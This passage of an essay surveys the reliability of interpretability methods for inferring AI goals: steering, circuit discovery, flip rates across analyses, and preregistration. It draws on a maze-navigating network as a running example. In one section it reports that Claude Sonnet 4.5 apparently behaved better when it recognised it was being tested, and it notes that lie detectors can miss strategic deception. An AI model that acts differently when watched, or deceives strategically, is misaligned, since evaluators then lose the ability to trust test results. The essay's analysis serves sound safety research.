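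A defender of these searches can reply that the line between a working direction and a dormant one depends on how we describe the network. This objection is stronger for a toy network than for GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues concede it for their toy network, where rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer makes the mixed direction the working one, and makes one of the other two disconnected and the other dormant. They also accept that, in the general case, a block can equivalently be described as holding two real records of the same variable whose effects normally cancel. But they find this implausible in GPT-2, because nearly every such block between two communicating components would have to contain a cancelling pair. A rotation in GPT-2 would also have to mix the activations of separate components.

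Dormant pathways are a particular risk for goal claims. An interpreter might use a search algorithm to find a direction that makes an agent act as if it wanted something else. If the algorithm finds one, the search itself may have created the effect. She can check by removing the disconnected part of the direction, and by swapping the whole component, to see whether the effect survives.

### Maps that fit any network

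This kind of search is part of a framework that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for interpretability. The framework is meant to guard against plausible but untested explanations. It covers tests like those in the XOR study, where researchers tried to map candidate algorithms onto a network. The function that matches an algorithm's variables to the network's activations is called an alignment map.

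How well a causal test works depends on which maps between the network and the algorithm the researcher allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, arbitrarily complex maps can match any network to any algorithm.

Roughly, this happens because the map itself can carry out the algorithm. If a layer's activations still differ from one input to another, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's step, and convert the result into activations that produce the required output. Random weights can preserve these differences quite well, so even an untrained network can seem to implement the algorithm.

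Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. They justify the restriction by the hypothesis that networks encode concepts linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Without the restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. An interpreter with a flexible enough map could therefore show that the maze network implements "go to the cheese", and a colleague could show equally well that it implements "go to the corner". If one map were simpler, it would be better evidence, but nobody has a rule for how much better.

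### Necessary and readable, but not transferable

An interpreter might hope that several imperfect tests together are enough. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put this to the test with attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked for simple computations with numbers, dates, times and digits. He asked four questions about a head:

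- Does removing it damage the behaviour?
- Can a probe read the task from its activation?
- After an ablation, does restoring its original activation repair the damage?
- If its activation moves to a different prompt, does the requested computation move too?

A head in the Qwen model did well on the first three tests for arithmetic with clock times. It was the leading member of a set of five heads, and removing the set did nearly four times as much damage on these prompts as on any other kind. Restoring the head's activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved its activation from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when he took the activation from another subtraction prompt instead. The activation had therefore carried over something general about the prompt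 rather than the instruction to add.

In the paper's main table, all eight heads or sets of heads that had passed the first three tests in this way failed the fourth. A separate experiment tested whether steering Qwen along a direction that a probe could read easily would switch it from one arithmetic operation to the other. The steering produced the intended answer in 0 of 32 trials.

These results don't rule out a component that carries a transferable instruction. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, and looked only at attention heads. In his positive controls, the method could insert a known task into a prompt that left the task open, which raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but it could not override a prompt that explicitly asked for something else.

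The fourth question is the most relevant for goals, because a goal claim covers situations other than the one in which the interpreter found her evidence. The task "Add these times" comes from the prompt, and a goal of the model's own might be more or less portable than such a task. Showing that a component is necessary, readable and repairable does not yet show that it carries a goal from one situation to another.

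### Claims that outrun the test

Researchers often describe such results in stronger words than the test supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They used the philosopher and computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs:

1. Association: activations in this layer predict whether the model refuses a request.
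2. Intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses.
3. Counterfactual: on this particular request, the model would have refused if the activations had been different.

They placed each method on a rung, and each claim on the rung that its wording suggests. They found that 53.5% of the claims were on a higher rung than the method. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because researchers had patched activations and then written about "the circuit", as though they had ruled out all others. Of all claims, 12.4% were two rungs too high, such as a probing result reported as what the model "encodes".

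The figure depends on analytic choices. Language models did the coding, and when seven of them classified the same claims, the share rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main figure while working interactively with human oversight, but gave 42% when it used a fixed prompt. Agreement on the wording of claims fell below the threshold the team had set in advance. The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", which is on the top rung in the coding rules but counts as a statement of association in the checklist at the end.

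Joshi and colleagues say that between 47% and 54% of claims use such language, depending on how one codes conventional phrases. They warn that this isn't evidence that the findings are unreliable, since many researchers use "encodes" loosely and qualify it elsewhere. A careful specialist may not be misled, but someone who reads in an abstract that a model "represents the goal of" something will probably take it literally. Taken literally, it is a claim about what the model would do if its situation changed, which neither a probe nor a single ablation can establish.

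### What steering shows about a goal

The most persuasive causal test is often steering, in which the researcher adds a direction v to the activations h, with a strength α:

h → h + αv

Steering a model along a direction v can make it more deceptive even if v isn't the model's goal of deceiving. Joshi and colleagues distinguish a control handle, which an outsider can use to change a behaviour, from a variable through which the model normally produces that behaviour. Steering shows only that v is a control handle. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work as well, and steering may exploit a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

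The key-collecting agent in the Cape Town thesis shows how much the two conclusions can differ. Without intervention, it nearly always went for the blue key first, but an edit to one layer sent it to the green key instead. An interpreter who saw only the steered runs could wrongly conclude that the agent normally goes for the green key first. The agent did normally collect green keys after blue ones, so the edit may have made it pursue an existing target earlier. Steering alone can't show whether the edit did this or gave the agent a new target.

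Steering a model towards a goal is weak evidence that it already had that goal, because steering can work almost as well on models that don't. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an interpreter can steer 90% of models that pursue G towards G, and 80% of models that don't. If she thought there was a 20% chance that a model pursued G, steering it successfully should raise her estimate only to about 22%.

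A failed test is also hard to interpret, because steering might fail against a competing instruction even if the direction is real. Quirke's inserted task worked when the prompt left the task open but failed against an explicit instruction. Averages can also hide failures. In the informal note on population statistics, steering appeared to strengthen smoothly with α but pushed the model the opposite way on a significant fraction of examples. Anyone who claims that v stands for a goal would need to explain those reversals.

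An interpreter can learn more by checking whether the steered model adapts its behaviour to the goal. Suppose she believes that v represents a desire for users' approval. If v only controls flattery, strengthening it should make the model compliment everyone more. If v controls the pursuit of approval, the model should pay more compliments to users who enjoy them and fewer to users who have said that compliments annoy them. The second result would be good evidence that v can set a goal, because the same change to v would increase or decrease flattery depending on which wins approval.

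Even so, the push might have created the goal. To find out whether the model was already pursuing approval, the interpreter has to study it without the push. She could measure whether v is more active when approval is at stake, then hold v at its value from a matched prompt where approval is not at stake. If the model had been tailoring its answers to please each user, it should now stop, while remaining just as able to identify what each user likes. A model that can no longer identify who enjoys compliments would also stop tailoring them, even if it were still pursuing approval.

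## How far conclusions move across defensible analyses

Most of the studies described so far changed one choice and held the others fixed. But an interpreter has to make all of these choices, and a colleague who made each one independently might report a different goal. Researchers in other fields use multiverse analysis to estimate how often such disagreements would occur.

### Running every analysis

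Steegen and colleagues proposed the method for psychology in 2016. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on visualising the results, gives their definition, in which a researcher repeats her analysis on every dataset that reasonable ways of processing the raw data could have produced. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to choices of measurement, model and estimation method. An interpreter facing the 540 possible analyses in the earlier example would run them all and report how the results are distributed.

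Some combinations don't belong in the multiverse because their options are incompatible. Others are defensible but answer different questions. For example, psychologists can score a detection task by the share of correct answers or by a measure that corrects for a person's tendency to say "yes". Either would pass peer review, but Short and colleagues point out that they measure different things, so researchers shouldn't treat them as interchangeable.

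Interpreters also have to decide which analyses address the same question before they can count disagreements. A network's activations can encode the cheese's location even if the network doesn't use it, so decoding the location with a probe doesn't contradict an ablation result showing that the network isn't using it. Choosing which analyses to compare gives the interpreter another degree of freedom.

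Researchers also disagree about how to read the results. *IPMAN* contrasts those who reduce a multiverse to one answer, for example by averaging p-values, with those who use it to find out which choices matter. It reports that scholars tend to favour the second use. They have good reason to, because the share of analyses that support a conclusion depends on which analyses someone listed. If 70% of an interpreter's analyses suggest that a network seeks cheese, that does not make it 70% likely that it does, because she might have listed five near-identical metrics that all favour that conclusion.

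### The flip rate

The flip rate is the probability that two distinct analyses, drawn at random from the multiverse, give different conclusions:

F = 1 − [Σ n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Here n is the number of analyses behind each conclusion, the sum runs over the conclusions, and N is the total number of analyses.

Suppose a team runs ten analyses of the maze network. In five, the team concludes that the network seeks the cheese; in three, that it seeks the corner; and in two, that it has both goals and context determines which one it pursues. The sum is 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 10×9 = 90, so F = 1 − 28/90 = 0.69. If two colleagues each picked a different one of the ten analyses at random, they would report different conclusions 69% of the time.

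That flip rate is close to the maximum of 0.73, which occurs when ten analyses split 4, 3 and 3 across three conclusions. A flip rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how many conclusions were possible.

F also depends on how finely the team distinguishes between conclusions. The formula counts "cheese" and "both" as disagreeing just as much as "cheese" and "corner". If the team asks only whether cheese is among the network's goals, the answer is yes in seven analyses and no in three, and F falls to 0.47 even though the analyses haven't changed.

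### Mahale's 15,840 analyses

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same tool would file the same account, and measured a flip rate for circuits. The paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026 and covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, completing a sentence with the correct name.

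The multiverse varied seven choices:

- the objective that the search for a circuit uses to score connections (seven options)
- the ablation baseline (seven)
- the way of corrupting the prompts (four, for the five baselines that use corrupted prompts)
- the success metric (four)
- the threshold that a circuit has to meet (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random seed, which selects the prompts (five).

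Every option came from published code. The baselines and corruptions form 5×4 + 2 = 22 combinations, and multiplying by the other choices gives 18,480 analyses. Every analysis that used one of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour lies and how many components it involves. Mahale did not use a language model for this step because the model's own variability would have obscured the result.

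The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of analyses. The highest possible figure was about 89%, because there were nine different statements. The most common statement, given by 41.1% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, given by 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

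### What weakens the headline

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. Mahale's circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections, and the two extremes account for 60% of the claims. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement. The counts imply that this was the statement about early layers, and these circuits supply about 87% of its support. The rival statement about late layers comes from small circuits, most of which probably have only 10 or 20 connections.

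Mahale says these two statements contradict each other. They do as filings, but they may conflict less as descriptions of the network. The ten strongest connections could be mostly in late layers while the strongest 10,000 are mostly in early ones.

The table shows how far the flip rate falls when pairs of analyses have something in common.

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
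| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same ablation baseline | 70.1% |
| Same success metric | 59.4% |
| Statement names only the layers | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, statement names only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

When circuit size is held fixed, real circuits are steadier than random ones, so the search finds something that random selection doesn't. Without that adjustment, random circuits look steadier (67.7%), but only because a large random circuit touches every component and can yield just one statement. Mahale planned the unadjusted comparison in advance and reports it, explaining why its direction is misleading.

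The 27% figure also averages over circuits of very different sizes. It includes the 2,692 analyses with the largest circuits, which never disagreed with others of their size. Among circuits with up to 2,000 connections, the disagreement rate within a size ranged from 34% to 58%. These rates are more relevant to interpreters than either headline figure, because interpreters usually want a circuit small enough to understand.

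Fixing any single choice has a limited effect on the flip rate. The success metric matters most for the statements but explains under 1% of the variation in circuit size, whereas the combination of ablation baseline and corruption explains 79%. The flip rate might fall a long way if everybody agreed on both, but the table can't show how far because it fixes one choice at a time.

The conclusions also depend on which analyses survive. Circuits almost always passed on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers without the circuit, but failed 78% of the time on sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounted for 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%.

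Mahale isn't quite right to call the measured flip rate a lower bound on the grounds that the software lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. Adding an option can raise the rate, but it can also lower it if the analyses that use the option tend to agree with the most common statement.

Mahale fixed the plan and wrote abstracts for both possible outcomes before the main run, so hindsight is less likely to have shaped the result. The 73% figure so far covers only one behaviour of one old model, but a repeat on another small model, Pythia-160M, is planned.

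### One mechanism behind many circuits

Two circuits can share few connections and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave a copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common, or from a mixture. For each model, the team searched for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions, which produced 75 circuits.

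In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits for different bands came from repeating the search. Two circuits for different bands shared about 37% of their combined connections, but two circuits for the same band shared only 39%. The circuits had looked specialised because of the low overlap between bands and because rare words needed somewhat larger circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They added the connections found in only one band's circuit to those common to all five conditions. The added connections helped on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and swapping activations between bands also worked almost perfectly. The team calls the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

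To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. The tests detected the difference in six networks where ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components.

Their conclusion still depends a little on the ablation baseline. When they replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, the specialised connections helped their own band more by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. The advantage almost vanished with zeros, but zeros also broke the larger models so badly that there was little left to compare. With averages, the advantage in the three largest models grew to 5 to 7 points but was no longer significant. The evidence favours one shared mechanism, though the tests could have missed a modest specialisation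 in the larger models.

Mahale regards this work as the strongest objection to the multiverse result. If a search picks at random from many interchangeable circuits, the flip rate only reflects which one it picked. Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse weren't interchangeable. Two of them were either both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, hardly more than chance would produce given their overall accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

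That reply works better for some circuits than for others. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time. Two circuits that barely perform the task will naturally fail on different prompts, so their disagreement tells us little about rival mechanisms. The best circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, so their low kappa reflects a few scattered errors.

The two studies may therefore both be right. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the words, and most of their circuits worked well, while Mahale varied the method and kept many circuits that didn't work well. Mahale also relied on fast methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one such method at the same circuit sizes, it recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for their slower method,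 so some of the 73% may come from weak methods.

### Noise in the estimates

Some of the instability has a simpler cause, which is that a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), by part of the team behind the XOR study, therefore treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. In its GPT-2 experiments, the standard deviation of a connection's importance was often about half the average when measured exactly, and often exceeded the average when measured with a fast approximation.

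A circuit search averages noisy scores for each connection over a set of prompts and keeps the connections above a cutoff, so a small change in a score can add or remove a connection. When one team drew new samples from the same prompts, pairs of the resulting circuits shared an average of 56% of their combined connections. The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if this figure is above 80%.

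Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On a task where Llama 3.2 1B Instruct has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, seven configurations produced circuits of 10 to 33 connections. Six of them disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, yet one of those six overlapped by only 9% with the circuit the team used as its reference. The same team found an overlap of 7% on the name-completion task, but that is weaker evidence that defensible analyses can produce different circuits, because the circuits there disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time.

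Méloux and colleagues note that we would expect this instability if several explanations fit equally well, but that it could also come from small samples or crude approximations, which better methods would reduce. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) provide some support for the second possibility in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. After they replaced a popular scoring rule with a more principled one, sampling new prompts changed the circuits no more than before, and often less.

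Better scoring did not remove the effect of wording. In GPT-2, prompts that tested the same grammar rule fell into two groups by sentence pattern, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search for one complete circuit per task may be hopeless, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. The copying study shows that lack of overlap alone can't establish this conclusion. But an interpreter who found a goal circuit using one kind of prompt would be unwise to assume that it also operates on other kinds.

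### What carries over to goals

All these measurements concern copying, grammar, names and years. A brief search found no multiverse analysis of a claim about a model's goal, so the flip rate for such claims appears to be unknown.

The rate at which goal claims change across defensible analyses could be lower than Mahale's. A claim about which layers produce a behaviour changes whenever the circuit moves, but a goal claim doesn't have to. One analyst might attribute the mouse's route to early layers and another to late ones, and both might conclude that it seeks cheese.

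It could also be higher. To get from a circuit to a goal, an interpreter has to label the parts and infer what they are for, and Mahale's program did neither. The tasks in these studies also have a known correct answer, which helps researchers discard circuits that don't work. An interpreter looking for an unknown goal has no such answer to check against.

A flip rate for goals would be most useful if it compared predictions instead of wording. Each analyst would predict what the network will do in a fixed list of new situations, and two analyses would count as different only if their predictions differed. "It seeks cheese" and "it seeks yellow objects" would agree in every maze where the cheese is the only yellow object, and disagree in a maze that also contained a banana. This would also avoid some of the disagreements that Short and colleagues warn about, in which two analyses give different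 answers because the analysts asked different questions.

Analysts would instead be free to choose the list of situations. A list of ordinary mazes would produce a reassuringly low flip rate, since most goal claims will have started from behaviour in such mazes.

### Evidence on expectations

A high flip rate shows that an interpreter could find the goal she expected, but it doesn't show how likely she is to report it. In the invented example, three of the ten analyses point to the corner. An interpreter who picks an analysis at random will report the corner 30% of the time, while one who expects the corner and keeps trying analyses until one points to it will report it every time. Expecting the corner could therefore raise the chance of reporting it by anywhere from 0 to 70 percentage points, with the flip rate at 0.69 throughout.

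To measure the effect, researchers would have to give several groups of interpreters the same network and tools, then tell one group the network's real goal, another a false goal, and a third nothing. The false hint is needed because, with only true hints, nobody could tell whether an interpreter had been misled by her expectations or helped by good information. A brief search found no experiment of this kind in interpretability.

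The closest experiment is in social science and used AI agents as analysts. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), a language model invented researchers who were for, against or neutral on a question about immigration and welfare, and agents playing these roles analysed the same survey dataset. They fitted 4,392 versions of the analysis, and according to the paper, the resulting range of conclusions is possible without major methodological errors. The experiment is feasible, and someone could adapt it to interpretability by giving agents conflicting expectations about a network. But agents instructed to play committed researchers may not act like people who sincerely expect a particular result.

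In related tests with human participants, *HIVE* (2021) examined explanations of how image classifiers identify birds. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in the prediction, which measures how readily an explanation persuades people that the model is right. To reduce confirmation bias, another task had them compare four predictions, each with its own explanation, and pick the correct one. Neither task gave participants an expectation beforehand, and recognising a bird is very different from finding a goal.

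Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raised this concern earlier in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that reliance on intuition had already led the field to misleading conclusions, and urged researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that could be proved false. Their case studies were methods for highlighting parts of an image and for interpreting single neurons. These cases give reason to suspect interpretations of goals too, but they don't provide an estimate of how large the effect is.

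### If the variables are a matter of judgement

Researchers also disagree about what it means when defensible analyses reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about what an interpreter is trying to find. Some think interpreters will always have this latitude, because a researcher must decide what the variables are before she can use causal methods to learn how one affects another.

Medicine has the same problem: whether obesity causes death depends on what would change people's weight, since losing it through exercise and losing it through illness have different effects. "Wanting approval" is at least as vague. It could mean flattering everyone or working out what each user likes to hear, and no experiment on activations can settle which the phrase means. Using a sparse autoencoder doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide whether its features make sense.

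On this view, researchers should define each variable in ordinary language, check many examples by hand, and publish the labelling procedure with the code so that others can dispute the definition directly.

Some flips aren't errors, because analysts can define the same term differently. If one means flattery and another means tailoring, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both be right. Although an interpreter can choose her definition freely, she can't choose what follows from it. Once she defines seeking cheese as taking the shortest route to the cheese wherever it lies, a single run in a new maze can count against her claim that the model seeks cheese.

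Checking examples by hand helps less in new situations. Ten people might agree on how to interpret a hundred runs in ordinary mazes but disagree about a mouse that stops in front of a picture of cheese.

### If the explanation is already in the network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network that handles new inputs well contains a definite, implicit explanation of its output for researchers to find. Such a network must have learned regularities in its training data, and the computations that use those regularities are the explanation. Researchers can observe these computations exactly, repeat any experiment and intervene anywhere, which few other sciences allow.

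They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, over some range of inputs, which is a stricter standard than reproducing the network's answers. They also require explanations to be falsifiable. If they are right, conclusions flip between analyses because the instruments are poor or the searches incomplete, and the flips don't show that there is no correct explanation to find. The shared core in the copying study fits this view well.

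The strict standard is useful for identifying goals. In some mazes, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" predict the same behaviour, but an account of the intermediate steps might still show whether the network computes where the cheese is and uses that to steer.

It has two limits, though. An explanation can match every activation on familiar inputs and still fail on unfamiliar ones, where the network may use parts that were inactive before. And a complete explanation doesn't have to include a goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks sometimes rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty heuristics. If the mouse follows a dozen rules of thumb about nearby walls and yellow pixels, an interpreter could describe every rule correctly and still have no good answer to what the mouse's goal is. Analysts would then name different goals because each had simplified the rules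 differently.

They also say the project depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. The conjecture may be true of the algorithms for copying but false of whatever leads a large model to pursue a goal.

### If a reading only has to be useful

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers can easily fool themselves, so they should judge their work by proxy tasks, which are concrete tests with measurable results that stand in for a larger aim. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations, and says it learned much more once it tested them on practical problems.

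The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little of what else was going on inside the model.

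If two analyses pick different directions and both expose the hidden behaviour, an evaluator can use either, even though they disagree. This is a strong argument against waiting for the one true explanation. Predictions can also serve as proxy tasks. For instance, Google DeepMind suggests finding a small change to a prompt that should stop a model from acting deceptively, then checking whether it does.

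A method that is useful in one setting may not be useful in another. Google DeepMind warns of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would pass a test made up of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically without saying so. The team also says the central difficulty in its main example is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of being tested and not from side effects. Finding that an edit raises misbehaviour to 8% in a test is useful for running better tests, but it is weaker evidence of what the unedited model would do on a real job.

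The interpreter can also influence the conclusion through her choice of task. If she expects the mouse to seek cheese, she can pick a task on which that assumption helps, such as predicting its route when the cheese is near the corner. But assuming that the mouse seeks the corner would also help on that task. A better task puts the cheese at the far end of a larger maze, in a position that none of the ten analyses used, and requires anyone who favours "both" to say beforehand which goal the mouse will pursue.

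## Fixing the analysis in advance: preregistration

An interpreter who has to predict which goal the mouse will pursue in a new maze can't adjust her answer afterwards. Preregistration extends this commitment to the whole analysis. Before looking at the results, the researcher writes down her hypotheses, her analyses and her rule for judging them, and files the document somewhere that records the date. In Gelman and Loken's notation, this replaces *T(y; φ(y))*, in which the analysis choices *φ* depend on the data *y*, with *T(y; φ)*, in which they are fixed in advance.

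### What a plan would contain

For a goal claim, the plan would name the layer, the dictionary, the ablation baseline and the success metric. It would also give a labelling rule rather than a label, so that a stranger could decide whether a feature counts as, say, a cheese feature.

A preregistration would also list the rival goals, with a result that would count against each. A prediction is of little use if a rival goal predicts the same thing. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study and writes as TurnTrout, invited readers to forecast the team's findings before the team published them. One reader raised a similar concern, asking whether the team had also written down what it would expect if its assumptions were false. Otherwise, the reader warned, a researcher can explain away a wrong prediction and keep her favorite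 assumptions.

Finally, the plan needs a rule for deviations, because software crashes and prompts turn out to be faulty. A good rule lets the researcher change her analysis but requires her to record when and why.

The example preregistration below is for the maze network, and its thresholds are made up. It adapts the experiment in which Mini and colleagues swapped in activations from other mazes.

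| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate goals | *Cheese*: reach the cheese wherever it is. *Corner*: reach the top-right square. *Both*: go for the cheese if it lies within five squares of the decision square in a straight line, and otherwise for the corner. |
| Mazes | 1,000 new mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. The cheese is within five squares of the decision square in 500 ("near") and further away in 500 ("far"). |
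| Layer | The layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels. |
| Dictionary | None. The channels are the units. |
| Labelling rule | A channel tracks cheese if its highest activation falls within one cell of the cheese in at least 90% of 2,000 placements, in mazes outside the 1,000. |
| Ablation baseline | Activations from another maze, whose cheese sits at a point on the original maze's path to the corner. The control uses a maze with the cheese in the same place as in the original. |
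| Success metric | The percentage of mazes in which the swap changes the most probable action at the decision square, minus the same percentage for the control. |
| Against *cheese* | Under 20 points in either set of mazes. |
| Against *corner* | 5 points or more in either set. |
| Against *both* | Under 20 points in the near mazes, or 5 points or more in the far ones. |
| Deviations | If fewer than four channels pass the labelling rule, the authors stop and report that. They date and explain any other change, and report the original analysis beside it. |
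| Prior knowledge | The authors have studied this network on other mazes, but have not run it on these. |

The thresholds are based on how a mouse with each goal should behave. A cheese-seeker should change course whenever the network's record of the cheese's position changes, while a corner-seeker should still head for the corner. A mouse with both goals should respond only when the cheese is near. With 500 mazes in each set, sampling error would typically move the metric by about three points.

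If the result were 30 points in the near mazes and 12 in the far ones, the authors would have to report that none of their three candidate goals fits. Without a plan, they would probably interpret the same result as evidence for "both".

### The predictions that the maze team invited

The maze team's procedure was less formal. Each member recorded predictions during the project. After the first round of experiments, TurnTrout published a list of questions and promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches.

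Some questions specified a measurable outcome. One was whether the team could edit the activations so that the mouse got the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often while still reaching the top-right corner at least 75% as often as before. Three readers put the chance of a 50% cut at 85–92% and the chance of a 99% cut at 25–60%.

That question is hard to fudge once the results are in, but because it is worded as whether "we can" make such an edit, the team could try a hundred edits and count only the best one. The specimen avoids this by specifying a single swap.

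For other questions, readers had to predict the team's own conclusions. One was the chance that "we will conclude" that the network combines at least two sub-policies, one roughly pursuing the cheese and the other the corner. One reader wrote "conclude what you want%" instead of a number. That was a fair reply, since the team could reach that conclusion whatever the network did. In a later post, Turner asked readers to predict whether similar edits would work in language models, and said the team's "qualitative judgment" would settle the question.

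A third group of questions was about the network's goals, but the list didn't specify what observation would resolve disagreements about them. Readers divided their credence among a single objective that the network plans for, several goals that depend on context, and something weirder than either. One reader gave 80% to the single objective, while another gave 99% to something weirder and answered "depends on your definition%" for the several goals.

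Forecasting one's own conclusions is still useful because it records researchers' expectations and shows readers which way any bias would run. This team favoured shard theory, which holds that agents have several goals that different situations activate, and it went on to report goals of this kind.

### How the predictions came out

The team promised a later review of its predictions, but its first report of results already settles some of them.

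The clearest success was a prediction about distance. Before the project began, Turner proposed one behavioural experiment to test whether the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters when the number of steps is held constant. It does, and Mini and colleagues point out that the usual account of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's behaviour depends on how soon it gets its reward, would not predict this.

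The answer to the question of whether the team could make the mouse get the cheese less often was probably yes too. When the team subtracted the cheese vector, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell by 96%, from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse became more likely to head for the corner. But the probability of turning towards the cheese is not quite the same as how often the mouse gets it.

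Another prediction failed. Mini and colleagues expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was further from the top-right region. A regression on that distance alone supported this, but in a regression with three other factors the sign reversed, so that greater distance predicted a higher chance of choosing the cheese. They say that they are confused by this. The main regression in their later paper leaves the factor out, because they kept only factors whose effects were robust across analyses. That rule is sensible, but a registered plan would have specified beforehand which regression would test the prediction.

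Turner recorded no prediction for the most striking result in the study. He had a hunch that moving the positive activations in channel 55 would move the mouse, and he was so keen to find out that he didn't write down a forecast first. The edit changes 0.003% of the layer's activations. The smallest edit for which readers gave forecasts changed 0.01%, and they put the chance that it would be enough at between 1% and 40%. However, they were estimating whether it would work "easily" in at least 75% of random mazes, and the team's first report doesn't include a count of mazes where the edit worked easily. When the team edited all eleven channels in three randomly generated mazes, the mouse was hard to steer in one of them.

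In line with the forecast about two sub-policies, the paper describes a network that can pursue both the cheese and the corner. But Mini and colleagues also admit that, because they expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, they wrongly dismissed mazes that fitted neither as "exceptions". They now think the mouse's goals are richer than those two. This is a first-hand account of expectations influencing how researchers read a network, an idea that had little direct support earlier. It also supports recording predictions, although the record didn't prevent the mistake.

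### What registration changed in psychology

Psychologists have more experience with registration. Its strictest form is the Registered Report, in which peer reviewers assess the study and the journal decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results (*An Excess of Positive Results*).

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The result was positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

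A rate of 96% is difficult to reach honestly. Suppose that each study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't. If a proportion *t* of the hypotheses are true, the expected share of positive results is

0.80*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*)

Even if every hypothesis is true, this comes to only 80%. A share of 44% implies that *t* is 0.52, so about half of the hypotheses would be true, which is believable.

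The 52-point gap can't be attributed to analytic freedom alone. Researchers chose which format to use, and those who chose Registered Reports may have been testing riskier ideas. The format also prevents both researchers from picking whichever analysis gives a positive result and journals from rejecting studies because they found nothing. Scheel and colleagues suggest that a reduction in either or both of these problems is a plausible reason for the gap.

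Filing a plan without a journal's promise to publish probably does less. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) compared a wider group of preregistered papers, including some Registered Reports, with papers that had no registration. They found positive results in 64% of the preregistered papers and 79% of the others, with median effects of 0.16 and 0.36. O’Mahony (2023) remarks in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, a thesis on matched pairs of papers, that there has been relatively little evidence on whether Registered Reports reduce bias as intended.

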